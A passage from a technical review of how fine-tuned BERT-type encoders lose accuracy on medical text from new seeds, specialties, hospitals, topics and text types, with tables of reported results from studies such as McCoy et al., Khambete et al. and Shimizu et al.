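In the two-cue example, every well-trained model fails in the same way because the training data favour the wrong cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. One of those models may have learned the right cue, but the held-out score can't identify it, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which model the developer gets.

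In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the MNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

The 100 models were then tested on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading cue. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy depended on the seed, ranging from 0% to 66.2% and averaging 19%, where guessing would give 50%. All 100 models failed on pairs whose first sentence is passive, scoring between 0% and 4%.

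McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good stopping points and reaches one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work supported this by finding that models that handled word order and models that only matched words lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

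D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each of five BERT models 20 times, and accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about a point. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have done almost nothing to find one that handled word order better. The correlation was about 0.4 for text with spelling errors, so MNLI accuracy would have been only a limited guide there.

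Picking the random seed with the best validation score can do little to improve test results, even when the validation and test data come from the same source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that results vary more between runs when the dataset is small. Newer encoders also vary. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on one dataset averaged 69.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

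The medical evidence is less direct, since the closest parallels to the BERT experiment use images or structured records. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports four training runs of a model that grades eye disease from photographs. Agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.882 ± 0.009 on the original collection and 0.410 ± 0.057 on another, where it was also about six times as variable. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records without free text. The versions had similar scores but differed in how much they relied on the timing and number of laboratory tests, which reflect hospital practice more than the state of the kidneys.

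The available figures on clinical text each come from within a single source. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, which tested encoders on radiology reports, redrawing the training sample changed F1 only slightly. The median standard deviation was 0.015 with 840 or fewer training examples and 0.006 with 1,260 or more, though one configuration reached 0.077. Results were less stable on the pathology reports studied by Hsu and colleagues, where BERT's F1 for the main tumour grade averaged 0.858 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The rarest grade made up 3% of reports, so a run that missed it had a much lower F1.

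Depression interviews include far fewer people than either. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) tested speech models, and the one that had looked most stable labelled every speaker healthy in two of three runs on a Chinese corpus with 10 test speakers. Good evidence suggests that fine-tuned encoders with equal scores on interviews would perform differently at another clinic, but this remains an inference. Such differences would matter to individual patients even if average performance stayed the same. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in training gave some patients different predictions from medical models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

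### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

The next mechanism does not require a shortcut. Suppose pretraining has given an encoder a good feature for low mood that responds equally to "I feel down", which is common in the training interviews, and "can't be bothered with anything", which appears only in patients' messages. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of these two phrasings in a text. The model's output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the weight in the new final layer, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set the feature's weights to b₁ = b₂ = 1.

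In linear probing, a developer freezes b₁ and b₂ and trains only v. Training sets v to 1, and the model classifies both phrasings correctly, including the one with no labelled examples.

Full fine-tuning trains all three weights together. If v starts at zero, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. But x₂ is zero in every training text, so the gradient for b₂ is zero and b₂ stays at 1. The model is exactly right on the training phrasing, but it gives 0.79 instead of 1 on the other phrasing because the final layer has adapted to a feature that changed only for the training phrasing.

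In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning two-layer linear networks can distort pretrained features and do worse than linear probing on shifted data. They then compared the two methods on ten image benchmarks with shifted test sets. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Fine-tuning did better on the two shifted sets designed to match the original data closely, and linear probing did better on the other eight. Stopping training early did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop.

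The theory requires a large shift and good pretrained features. A patient's message is certainly very different from an interview transcript, but it is doubtful that the pretrained features are good enough for clinical text. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, frozen features came within about two points of fine-tuned ones in-distribution. On the pathology reports the gap was 43 points, so freezing the encoder would have preserved features that were of little use for that task.

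Hsu and colleagues use the word "distorts" to describe their own results. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained only on biomedical abstracts, had the highest average F1 of the frozen models and tied for the lowest after fine-tuning. But when frozen it scored 0.494 to BERT's 0.493, and all the tests used reports from the same hospital. The results show that fine-tuning reshapes an encoder's features on clinical text, but not that this reshaping causes failures elsewhere.

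A result from depression interviews suggests that distortion is not the main problem there. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a system for CMDC, a corpus of Chinese interviews, that fits a logistic regression to vectors from a frozen encoder. It reached an F1 of about 0.95 on new people from CMDC. On MODMA, another Chinese corpus, its macro F1 was 0.265, exactly what a model would score by giving all 36 people the same label if that label were correct for 13 of them. Its AUC of 0.672 means it still ranked people somewhat better than chance. Since fine-tuning had not distorted the encoder, the failure must come from the cues the logistic regression picked up, the labels, the cut-off or some combination of these.

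Fine-tuning may also make it harder for a model to detect text unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reports this for RoBERTa on general text. The study concerns detection, not whether the model labels such text correctly.

### Word pieces, cut-off text and the single vector

BERT's fixed vocabulary is one feature of its design that can add to the loss in performance. Fine-tuning adjusts the network only to the word pieces in the training texts, not to the fragments that new drug names and misspellings produce.

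Good evidence links fragmentation, the splitting of words into many pieces, to poorer results. Across three test collections in *ALEE* (2026), languages whose text splits into more pieces had worse embeddings (the vectors a model produces for a text), with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.79. But these languages also tend to have complex word forms and little training text, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found the same splitting in Arabic medical text, where it lengthens the input and leaves less room for context. That study tested large language models and offers fragmentation only as a plausible explanation for their weaker Arabic results. A specialised medical vocabulary reduces the splitting, but Hsu and colleagues cite three studies in which models with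 such vocabularies were vulnerable to spelling mistakes, which patients often make.

The second feature is the 512-token limit. By Burdisso and colleagues' count, Ellie's prompts add about 567 tokens to the participant's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. A standard BERT given both sides would therefore process roughly the first quarter, leaving out the questions about past mental health, which come much later. Within DAIC-WOZ, this handicap is consistent because every interview opens in much the same way. In a general practice consultation, the first 512 tokens are likely to contain the main complaint, so the same cut gives the classifier a different kind of text.

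Cutting text does not always hurt performance. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025), BERT models given randomly chosen sentences from long scientific papers did reasonably well and sometimes beat models given the whole text. Drawing a new random selection each time a paper came up in training, and taking a majority vote over ten selections at test time, helped further. The researchers suggest that random selection avoids the bias of always keeping the same kind of sentence. If they are right, the main danger for clinical conversations is always keeping the opening. Truncation can't explain the collapse on MODMA, because Ishikawa and Duke had changed the system to split overlong answers and average the results instead of cutting them off.

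The third feature is that the classifier bases its decision on a single summary vector. The telling prompts sit close together, whereas Burdisso and colleagues found patients' useful words scattered throughout the interview. A concentrated cue is probably easier to carry into one vector than a scattered one, which would further favour shortcuts. Hsu and colleagues also found that the feature space becomes much sparser during fine-tuning on pathology reports. If the summary vector keeps mainly what separates the training labels, a symptom that was redundant in training may be hard to recover when the shortcut disappears. This last point is conjecture, since neither study compared a single vector with other ways of combining the text when the data source changed.

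## How much is lost when the topic, specialty or hospital changes?

Few researchers have tested a model of health conversations in a new setting where only one thing had changed. For example, the two sets of Chinese depression interviews that Ishikawa and Duke used differ in several ways. Clinical notes allow better-controlled comparisons, so most of the evidence in this section comes from them, with some from social media and web articles.

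Researchers can measure the loss in two ways. One is to compare the model's score on the new text with its score on text like its training data, but this mixes the effect of the change with any difference in difficulty between the two sets of text. The other is to compare the model with one trained on the new text, testing both on the same examples. This comes closer to measuring the loss caused by training on different text. The two methods can give quite different results.

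### Other specialties in the same hospital

Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, fine-tuned SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, on sentences from the intensive care notes of one Boston hospital. Each of the 2,955 sentences names a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine), and the model classifies whether the patient has, doesn't have or may have that disease. Models trained on one specialty had an average AUC of 0.92 on held-out sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed it with other specialties and 0.83 on test sets from other specialties only.

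These averages hide where the loss occurred. The table gives the AUC for each pairing, averaged over the three labels.

| Trained on | Tested on oncology | Tested on cardiology | Tested on pulmonology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Cardiology | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pulmonology | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In four of the six moves between specialties, the transferred model scored at most 0.04 lower than the locally trained model. The cardiology model did slightly better on pulmonology sentences than on cardiology sentences. The large losses were in the two moves into oncology, where the transferred models scored 0.76 and the locally trained one 0.97.

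All of the oncology test sentences came from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and so did about 55% of the oncology training sentences. In cardiology and pulmonology the share was 4% or less. The figure of 0.83 therefore reflects a change of document type as well as a change of specialty, which Khambete and colleagues list as a limitation.

The labelling rules may have added to the problem. The annotators marked a sentence "no" if a relative rather than the patient had the disease, and discharge summaries often record a family history of cancer. A model trained on tachycardia and pneumonia would have seen few such sentences. This would fit the cardiology model's AUC on oncology, which was 0.62 for "no" but 0.93 for "maybe". However, the study did not examine individual errors.

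Lee, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Disease Named Entity Recognition in Medical Records*, also found that models performed fairly well after a change of department. They trained three encoders to find disease names in the records of one hospital's Medical department and tested them on its other departments, where the average F1 was between 0.847 and 0.863. All 328 records came from the same Boston hospital, so the experiment can't support their conclusion that it removes the concern about using one hospital's training data at another.

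The loss was larger for an epilepsy pipeline at the University of Pennsylvania, where the disease and the hospital stayed the same but the writers changed. Researchers there fine-tuned BERT-type models on 700 notes by epileptologists, neurologists who specialise in epilepsy. The models classify whether a patient is seizure-free and extract the text giving seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. The researchers then ran the pipeline, without further training, on 100 notes by other neurologists and 100 by doctors outside neurology.

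The model's agreement with human annotators on seizure freedom was 0.17 lower on neurologists' notes than on epileptologists' notes, and another 0.12 lower on non-neurologists' notes. The notes weren't much harder for people. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as well on the neurologists' notes as on the epileptologists' (a kappa of 0.82 on both, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat less on the non-neurologists' notes (0.74).

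A change in the mix of cases can hide a loss in extraction performance. On the non-neurologists' notes, F1 was at least 0.11 lower than on the epileptologists' notes when the note contained the answer, but the models were just as good at returning nothing when it didn't. Only 7% of the non-neurologists' notes gave a seizure frequency, compared with 36% of the epileptologists', so the overall F1 for seizure frequency rose by 0.12 even though the models were worse at finding it.

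### Another hospital

The same researchers tested the pipeline on 100 epileptologists' notes from the University of Michigan. Extraction barely changed, with agreement of 0.89 for seizure frequency and 0.87 for the date of the last seizure, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 at the pipeline's own hospital. Agreement on seizure freedom fell by 0.12, less than it fell on neurologists' notes from that hospital.

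The pipeline reads only one section of each note, and Michigan's notes didn't always have that section's heading, so the researchers wrote new rules to find the passage. The rules captured all the relevant information in 85% of notes, and the missing text may explain part of the 0.12 drop. For Michigan, a reviewer judged the pipeline's output directly instead of annotating the notes first, which could have inflated the scores.

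*A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CancerBERT, an encoder trained at the University of Minnesota to extract eight kinds of detail, such as tumour size and stage, from breast cancer notes. At the Mayo Clinic, where annotators followed the same guideline as at Minnesota, CancerBERT reached a micro-F1 (an F1 that pools all the extracted items) of 0.864. A version trained entirely at Mayo reached 0.932, so training elsewhere lowered the score by about 0.07.

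A second experiment suggests that CancerBERT relied partly on memorized terms. Zhou and colleagues replaced the cancer details in the Minnesota test notes with terms that appeared only in Mayo's notes. CancerBERT's micro-F1 on the altered notes was 0.616. This test is harsher than a real change of hospital, because every substituted term is new and some may fit their sentences badly. Two older kinds of model scored 0.354 and 0.210, so CancerBERT made more use of context.

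The largest loss between similar hospitals was in trauma coding. In *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a BERT-type model that assigns codes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which records the place and severity of an injury. They trained it on 10,827 records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and tested it on 2,389 later records from that hospital and 244 from an emergency centre in the same city.

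Accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.713, AUC from 0.997 to 0.859 and macro F1 from 0.843 to 0.680. Tang and colleagues say that these results show "high generalization ability". An accuracy of 71% is far above chance with more than 300 possible codes, but the share of wrong codes rose from 10% to 29%, so a hospital relying on the original accuracy would get nearly three times as many errors as it expected. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the external accuracy is about 65% to 77%. The external AUC and macro F1 are less certain, because the 244 records are spread over 83 codes, or about three per code.

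Some of these errors may be disagreements between coders. The scale leaves room for judgement, and Tang and colleagues point out that institutions may apply it differently. If so, part of the loss is concept shift, and even a perfect reader of the text would have lost points.

The clearest case of a model losing nothing at a new hospital comes from Oxfordshire. Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, fine-tuned Bio+Clinical BERT, which has extra pretraining on medical text, on prescriptions from three Oxford hospitals. The model classified the short text in which clinicians give their reason for prescribing an antibiotic, such as "UTI" or "chest infection". Its average F1 over 11 categories was 0.97 on 2,000 other Oxford prescriptions and 0.98 on 2,000 from a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

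This move was easy for several reasons. The ten most common entries account for 41% of the Oxford prescriptions, and the 4,000 entries used in training account for 84%, so most of the Oxford test prescriptions probably repeat a training example word for word. Many in Banbury probably do too. The same team labelled the text from both places, which rules out the kind of labelling disagreement that may have affected the trauma codes.

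Banbury's entries were probably also easier. GPT-4, which had no training examples from either place, scored 0.71 in Oxford and 0.86 in Banbury, and a set of keyword rules scored 0.71 and 0.74. The easier entries could therefore have masked a small loss from moving the encoder, but its F1 of 0.98 leaves little room for one. The result is good evidence that an encoder can move between hospitals when the text is short and formulaic.

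### A word whose meaning depends on the ward

Performance can fall much further when the hospital and specialty change together. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) draws on snippets of notes around words that can express a judgement of the patient, such as "difficult" or "compliant". Three clinicians labelled each snippet as stigmatising, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. The researchers fine-tuned GatorTron, an encoder pretrained on clinical text, on notes from delivery wards at Mount Sinai in New York.

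GatorTron fine-tuned on delivery notes had an F1 of 0.96 on other delivery notes and 0.66 on discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, which come from many specialties in a Boston hospital. Landi and colleagues describe this as a 44% drop, but by their scores it is about 30%. A model trained on the Boston notes dropped less when tested on delivery notes, from 0.80 to 0.71. Landi and colleagues conclude that training on a variety of specialties helps a model to generalise.

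Comparing the models on the same test reverses that ranking. On delivery notes, the Boston model scored 0.71, about 0.25 below the local model's 0.96. On discharge summaries, the New York model scored 0.66, about 0.14 below the local model's 0.80. The Boston model fell less mainly because it scored lower on its own hospital's notes, which is unsurprising for a model trained on part of a set of 275 snippets. The experiment can't separate the effect of specialty from that of hospital, because both changed.

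The sampling method probably added to the loss. The Boston set has five snippets for each of 55 words, but 13 of those words never appear in the delivery notes, so about a quarter of the Boston snippets centre on a word that the New York model had no examples of.

Other words appear in both places but are used differently. In delivery notes, "difficult" may describe an extraction, which is neutral, but the Boston notes call one patient "a difficult historian", and the clinicians labelled that stigmatising. This isn't strictly concept shift, because the same clinicians labelled both sets and would presumably have given that sentence the same label in either hospital. The model may have learned to treat a word as neutral because it usually is in one ward, which leads to errors in another.

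### New topics from familiar sources

A change of topic may do little harm if the sources stay the same. In *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025) sorted health and biology articles from 17 sources into scientific, popular, alternative-medicine and disinformation texts. They fine-tuned BioBERT, a BERT model with extra pretraining on biomedical papers, and tested it on 511 articles about three topics absent from its training data: climate change, pandemics and urine. Its overall score was 0.89, compared with 0.88 on familiar topics.

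The scores for individual classes changed more than the overall score. F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.96 for alternative medicine, but fell from 0.83 to 0.75 for popular articles and from 0.89 to 0.83 for disinformation, the class the dataset exists to detect. The drop for disinformation was much smaller than the drop for the trauma codes.

The model may also not recognise disinformation as such. The disinformation texts come from sites that experts had classified as spreading it, so the model could use the house-style cue that Verma described. In a simpler model trained on the same collection, words such as "Delhi" and "India" pointed to alternative medicine because many studies of it come from India. The test on new topics leaves such cues in place. Testing familiar topics from new sources would remove them, but Seidlmayer and colleagues did not report that experiment.

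Depression data from social media have a similar problem, with topics serving as proxies for the illness. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on several platforms and found that they performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well such classifiers work.

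*Then and Now*, a later paper by two of the same researchers (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022), shows what these factors can look like. It re-examined a widely used Twitter dataset with 477 people who had announced a depression diagnosis and 872 controls. The depressed group had unusually many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group had unusually many daily horoscopes. Fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities when the tweets were collected, which partly explains the link with fan accounts. But a classifier that relied on that link would be of little use in a clinic, or on Twitter a few years later.

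Harrigian and Dredze filtered out such content and then measured how well a classifier worked on tweets from a different period. They used a logistic regression on word counts, not an encoder. Trained on tweets from 2012–2015, it had an AUC of 0.71 on that period and 0.66 on 2015–2018. A classifier trained on 2015–2018 also scored 0.66 on those years, so the drop occurred because the later tweets were harder to classify. One possible reason is that a diagnosis announced years earlier no longer described the person. Classifiers trained on later tweets did do worse on earlier ones, scoring 0.65 and 0.66 on 2012–2015, compared with 0.71 for the classifier trained on those years.

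Many of these results fit the idea that similarity of source and wording matters more than topic. The SciBERT models lost little between cardiology and pulmonology, whose sentences came from similar kinds of notes. The epilepsy pipeline worked better on notes from specialists in another state than on notes from non-specialists in its own hospital, and BioBERT handled new topics from sources like those in its training data. The trauma model fits less well, because it lost 18 points of accuracy between two hospitals in the same city that supplied the same kinds of information. Differences in coding may explain that loss, but nobody has measured them. DistilBERT's losses on new topics in Verma's audit show that topic can also matter in its own right. Similarity of source and wording is a reasonable default explanation, but none of these studies varied topic and source separately while keeping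 the labelling fixed.

### Which details survive the move

When an encoder is used on notes unlike its training data, its performance holds up much better for some kinds of information than for others. De-identification, the removal of names, dates and other identifying details before a hospital shares its notes, is a good example because the encoder must find many kinds of detail at once. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa v3 on about 13,000 Stanford notes labelled by a large language model. They tested it on 1,381 other Stanford notes with labels checked by people, and on 1,304 notes from i2b2 2014, an older public collection.

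The table gives the model's recall for each kind of detail. In the first two columns, a detail counts as found if the model marked at least 80% of its characters. The last two columns give recall for individual tokens.

| Detail | Whole items, Stanford | Whole items, i2b2 | Tokens, Stanford | Tokens, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' names | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Patients' names | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
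| Dates | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ID numbers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Hospital names | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Other places | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Ages | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

After the move, the model still found most names of people but missed about three in five hospital names. This is probably because doctors' names follow patterns common to most notes, such as a title before a surname, while notes from one health system repeat the same few hospital names, which a model can memorise. Posada and colleagues conclude that dates, ID numbers and phone numbers transfer reliably, but hospital names and places do not. Of the three types they call reliable, their i2b2 results support only dates, because recall fell by 0.26 for ID numbers and 0.29 for phone numbers.

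Posada and colleagues attribute the near-zero score for ages to differences in how the two collections define an age. The model still marked 86% of the tokens in i2b2's ages, but only about a third of the tokens it marked as ages were ones that i2b2 counted. Scoring by token also shrinks the loss for hospital names from 0.40 to 0.15, so part of that loss is disagreement about where a name begins and ends. These disagreements matter for privacy because a partly hidden name may still identify a hospital.

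Hospital names are not always hard to find. Two other models in the study were trained on 46,313 radiology reports. One found 87% of the hospital names in i2b2, though only 59% of what it marked as hospital names was correct. It marked 98% of the tokens in doctors' names but recovered only 25% of those names as whole items. Which details a model still finds in new notes therefore depends on its training notes and their labelling rules as well as on the type of detail.

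The study also found that the Stanford model's recall for hospital names on those radiology reports was 0.02. That figure is weak evidence of how well the model transfers, because the researchers had to match the radiology label for equipment vendors to the label for hospitals.

### Predicting the loss from similarity

If a model does worse on text unlike its training data, a hospital might predict the loss by measuring how unlike the two are, before it labels anything. Khambete and colleagues tested this. They used SciBERT before fine-tuning to turn each sentence into a vector, and computed the cosine distance between every training sentence and every test sentence:

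distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and grows as they diverge. The median distance over all sentence pairs gave one number for each pairing of a training set and a test set. There were seven training sets and seven test sets, each made up of one, two or three specialties, which gave 49 pairings.

Greater distance went with lower AUC. A straight line through the 49 points explained 35% of the variation in AUC for "yes" and 30% for "no", but only 0.3% for "maybe". The slope for "yes" was −5.3, so an increase of 0.01 in distance predicts a fall of about 0.05 in AUC. Because the slope is this steep and all 49 distances lie between 0.216 and 0.253, a hospital would have to measure its distance very precisely for the line to be useful.

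Individual predictions could be far off. The pulmonology model was almost as far from the oncology test sentences (0.241) as the cardiology model was from the pulmonology ones (0.242), but their average AUCs were 0.76 and 0.90. The points are also not independent, because the same models and sentences appear in many of them. The eight lowest AUCs for "yes" all come from models trained without oncology and tested on sets that included it. The line may therefore reflect only the difference between oncology's discharge summaries and everything else, counted several times.

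Zhou and colleagues compared vocabulary instead of sentence vectors. They gave each word a weight that rises with its frequency in a document and falls with the number of documents that contain it, then measured how similar the average weights were at the two hospitals (1 means identical). The similarity was 0.54 for the full notes but averaged 0.91 for the cancer terms. Someone who compared only the full notes might have expected a much larger loss than the 0.07 that occurred.

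Across the eight kinds of cancer detail, performance tended to drop less when the two hospitals' terms were more similar, with a correlation of −0.71 for CancerBERT. With only eight points, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.94 to −0.01. Tumour site and tumour size fit this pattern, with the least similar terms and the lowest scores at Mayo (0.71 and 0.75). Cancer stage doesn't fit, because its terms were almost identical at the two hospitals (similarity of 0.997) but CancerBERT scored 0.83 and the local model scored 0.95.

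Lee and colleagues also compared the disease names used in different hospital departments. The similarity of this vocabulary had a rank correlation of 0.43 with F1, and they concluded that it did not predict performance well. Measuring similarity this way requires someone to mark the relevant terms in the new notes first, and a hospital with those labels could test the model directly.

The epilepsy researchers tested whether the notes that the pipeline got right were closer to its training notes than those it got wrong. They were closer on three of four measures for each kind of task. The text around the key sentence mattered more than the sentence itself for classifying seizure freedom, but less for extraction. The key sentences from all three groups of doctors were about equally similar in meaning to the training notes. The surrounding text was most similar for epileptologists, less so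 for neurologists and least for other doctors, so comparing only the key sentences would have missed much of the change.

Measuring the similarity between texts also doesn't detect a change in the labelling rules, which accounts for most of the loss on ages in i2b2. A large distance between texts is therefore a good reason to expect a loss, but performance can also drop when the texts are similar.

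## How much is lost when the register or type of text changes?

Most comparisons between specialties and hospitals moved a model from one set of clinicians' notes to another, but in practice the type of text often changes too. A developer may train on published case reports and process ward notes, or train on long posts and classify short comments. Even a different kind of author can matter, as the epilepsy pipeline did worse on notes by non-specialists. Three studies tested larger changes in register or text type. In two, encoders lost between 14 and 24 points of F1, and in the third their AUC fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.70. Two of the three also changed what the labels meant, so the change of register explains only part of those losses.

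### How notes, consultations and posts differ

The same fact can be worded very differently in different types of text. The table gives invented examples for a patient who has no chest pain.

| Type of text | How it might record the fact |
|---|---|
| Clinician's note | "Denies CP" |
| Case report | "The patient reported no chest pain." |
| Consultation | The doctor asks about pain in the chest and the patient says "Not really, no." |
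| Short post | "heart racing again but at least my chest doesnt hurt" |

Clinical notes and case reports describe the patient in the third person, while patients speak or write in the first. Negation also works differently in a consultation, because the symptom and the patient's "no" come from different speakers.

Doctor-patient conversations can be more than three times as long as clinical notes. In *Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data*, Naik, Lehman and Rosé (2020) collected notes that averaged 652 tokens and conversation transcripts that averaged 2,309. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (Chen and Hirschberg, 2024) reports a similar ratio for one public collection, with averages of 1,931 tokens for conversations and 663 for the matching notes. In another collection, the conversations averaged only 152 tokens and the notes 60. A sentence in a note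 can also combine information from several utterances. In the corpus behind *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (2020), each note sentence draws on an average of 3.84 utterances, though the most common number is one.

Clinicians rarely explain the abbreviations in their notes, and many are ambiguous. One German dictionary lists 61 possible meanings for "KS", including caesarean section and cold sweats (*A Medical Information Extraction Workbench to Process German Clinical Text*, 2022). Notes also contain errors that an editor would remove from a journal article, such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture" (*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, 2023).

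Clinical notes also vary in style. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) describes general practitioners' entries as ungrammatical shorthand and hospital discharge letters as well-formed prose. Style can also vary with the patient. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found shorter words and fewer proper nouns in notes about patients who don't speak English, and more pronouns in notes about women.

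Grammar also changes. Naik and colleagues tried a crude rule that treats every verb as an event, meaning something that happens or holds true. The rule found 67% of the events in news articles and 68% in conversations, but only 41% in clinical notes, because clinicians express many events as nouns ("excision", "irrigation"). In conversations, fewer than half of the verbs it picked out were events.

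Lay vocabulary is the most obvious difference, but translating it word for word would not close the gap. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes from recorded visits with the versions that clinicians finalised. Clinicians changed "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" and "sugar" to "glucose", but dictionary-matched swaps accounted for only 1.2% of the lay terms they deleted. The counts of lay and clinical terms both fell by just under 30%, so the clinicians mostly shortened the drafts. A raw transcript would differ more from the final text, because the drafts were already notes. Patients' own writing also has spelling errors and its own syntax, as *From Witch's Shot to Music Making Bones* (2020) observed in a German health forum.

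### From news to notes and consultations

Naik and colleagues built an event extractor, a model that marks each word referring to an event, by feeding BERT's vectors into a small recurrent network trained on news articles. They tested it on their clinical notes and conversations, 45 of each, drawn from the same three specialties so that topic would differ little between the two.

| Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
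|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80.6 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Clinical notes | 85.7 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| Conversations | 75.0 | 63.6 | 68.9 |

Replacing BERT with ClinicalBERT, which has extra pretraining on clinical notes, did not help. F1 was 65.4 on notes and 65.8 on conversations.

On notes, most of the words the model marked as events were correct, a higher share than on news, but it missed 44% of the events. Unfamiliar words are one likely reason. About 52% of the events in the notes were words that did not appear in its news training data, and F1 on those words was 61.2, compared with 73.5 on familiar ones. Many of the unfamiliar words it recognised had common endings such as "-ed", "-ing" or "-tion". But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because only 21% of the events in the conversations were new words, and the model's performance dropped almost as much there. Even on familiar words, its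 F1 was about 10 points below its score on news.

Another likely reason is that the labelling rules define an event differently for news articles and clinical notes. The news rules exclude habits, such as taking one's blood pressure regularly, and most long-term states, such as a history of lung disease. Naik and colleagues included both because both matter in medicine. A model that had learned the news rules perfectly would leave these words unmarked, and the test would count each one as a miss. This fits the results on the notes, where precision rose and recall collapsed. Part of the loss is concept shift, a change in what counts as an event, although Naik and colleagues present the problem as covariate shift, in which only the texts change. The overall scores don't show how large that part is.

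### From case reports to progress notes

In a Japanese experiment, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) tested models that mark disease names, using 148 published case reports and 100 simulated progress notes (*Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*). Progress notes are the brief records that hospital doctors keep of a patient's course. Ten doctors each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style they use at work, and two annotators labelled the resulting notes by the same guidelines already in use for the case reports.

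The study compared a Japanese BERT with a Japanese version of LLaMA-3.1, a large language model with 8 billion weights. Both models were trained on the same examples. BERT classified each token, whereas LLaMA repeated the sentence with tags around the disease names. The table gives exact-match F1, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 73.7 | 78.4 |
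| Case reports | Progress notes | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 55.5 | 67.2 |

Changing the type of text lowered scores by nearly the same amount in both directions when each model was compared with one trained on the target type. BERT trained on case reports scored 19.9 points lower on progress notes than BERT trained on progress notes, and the reverse gap was 18.2. For LLaMA, the gaps were 12.1 and 11.2. Training on progress notes looks much riskier if each model is instead compared with its own score on the type of text it was trained on. By that measure, BERT lost 13.9 points in moving from case reports to progress notes and 24.2 in the other direction, while LLaMA lost 8.6 and 14.7.

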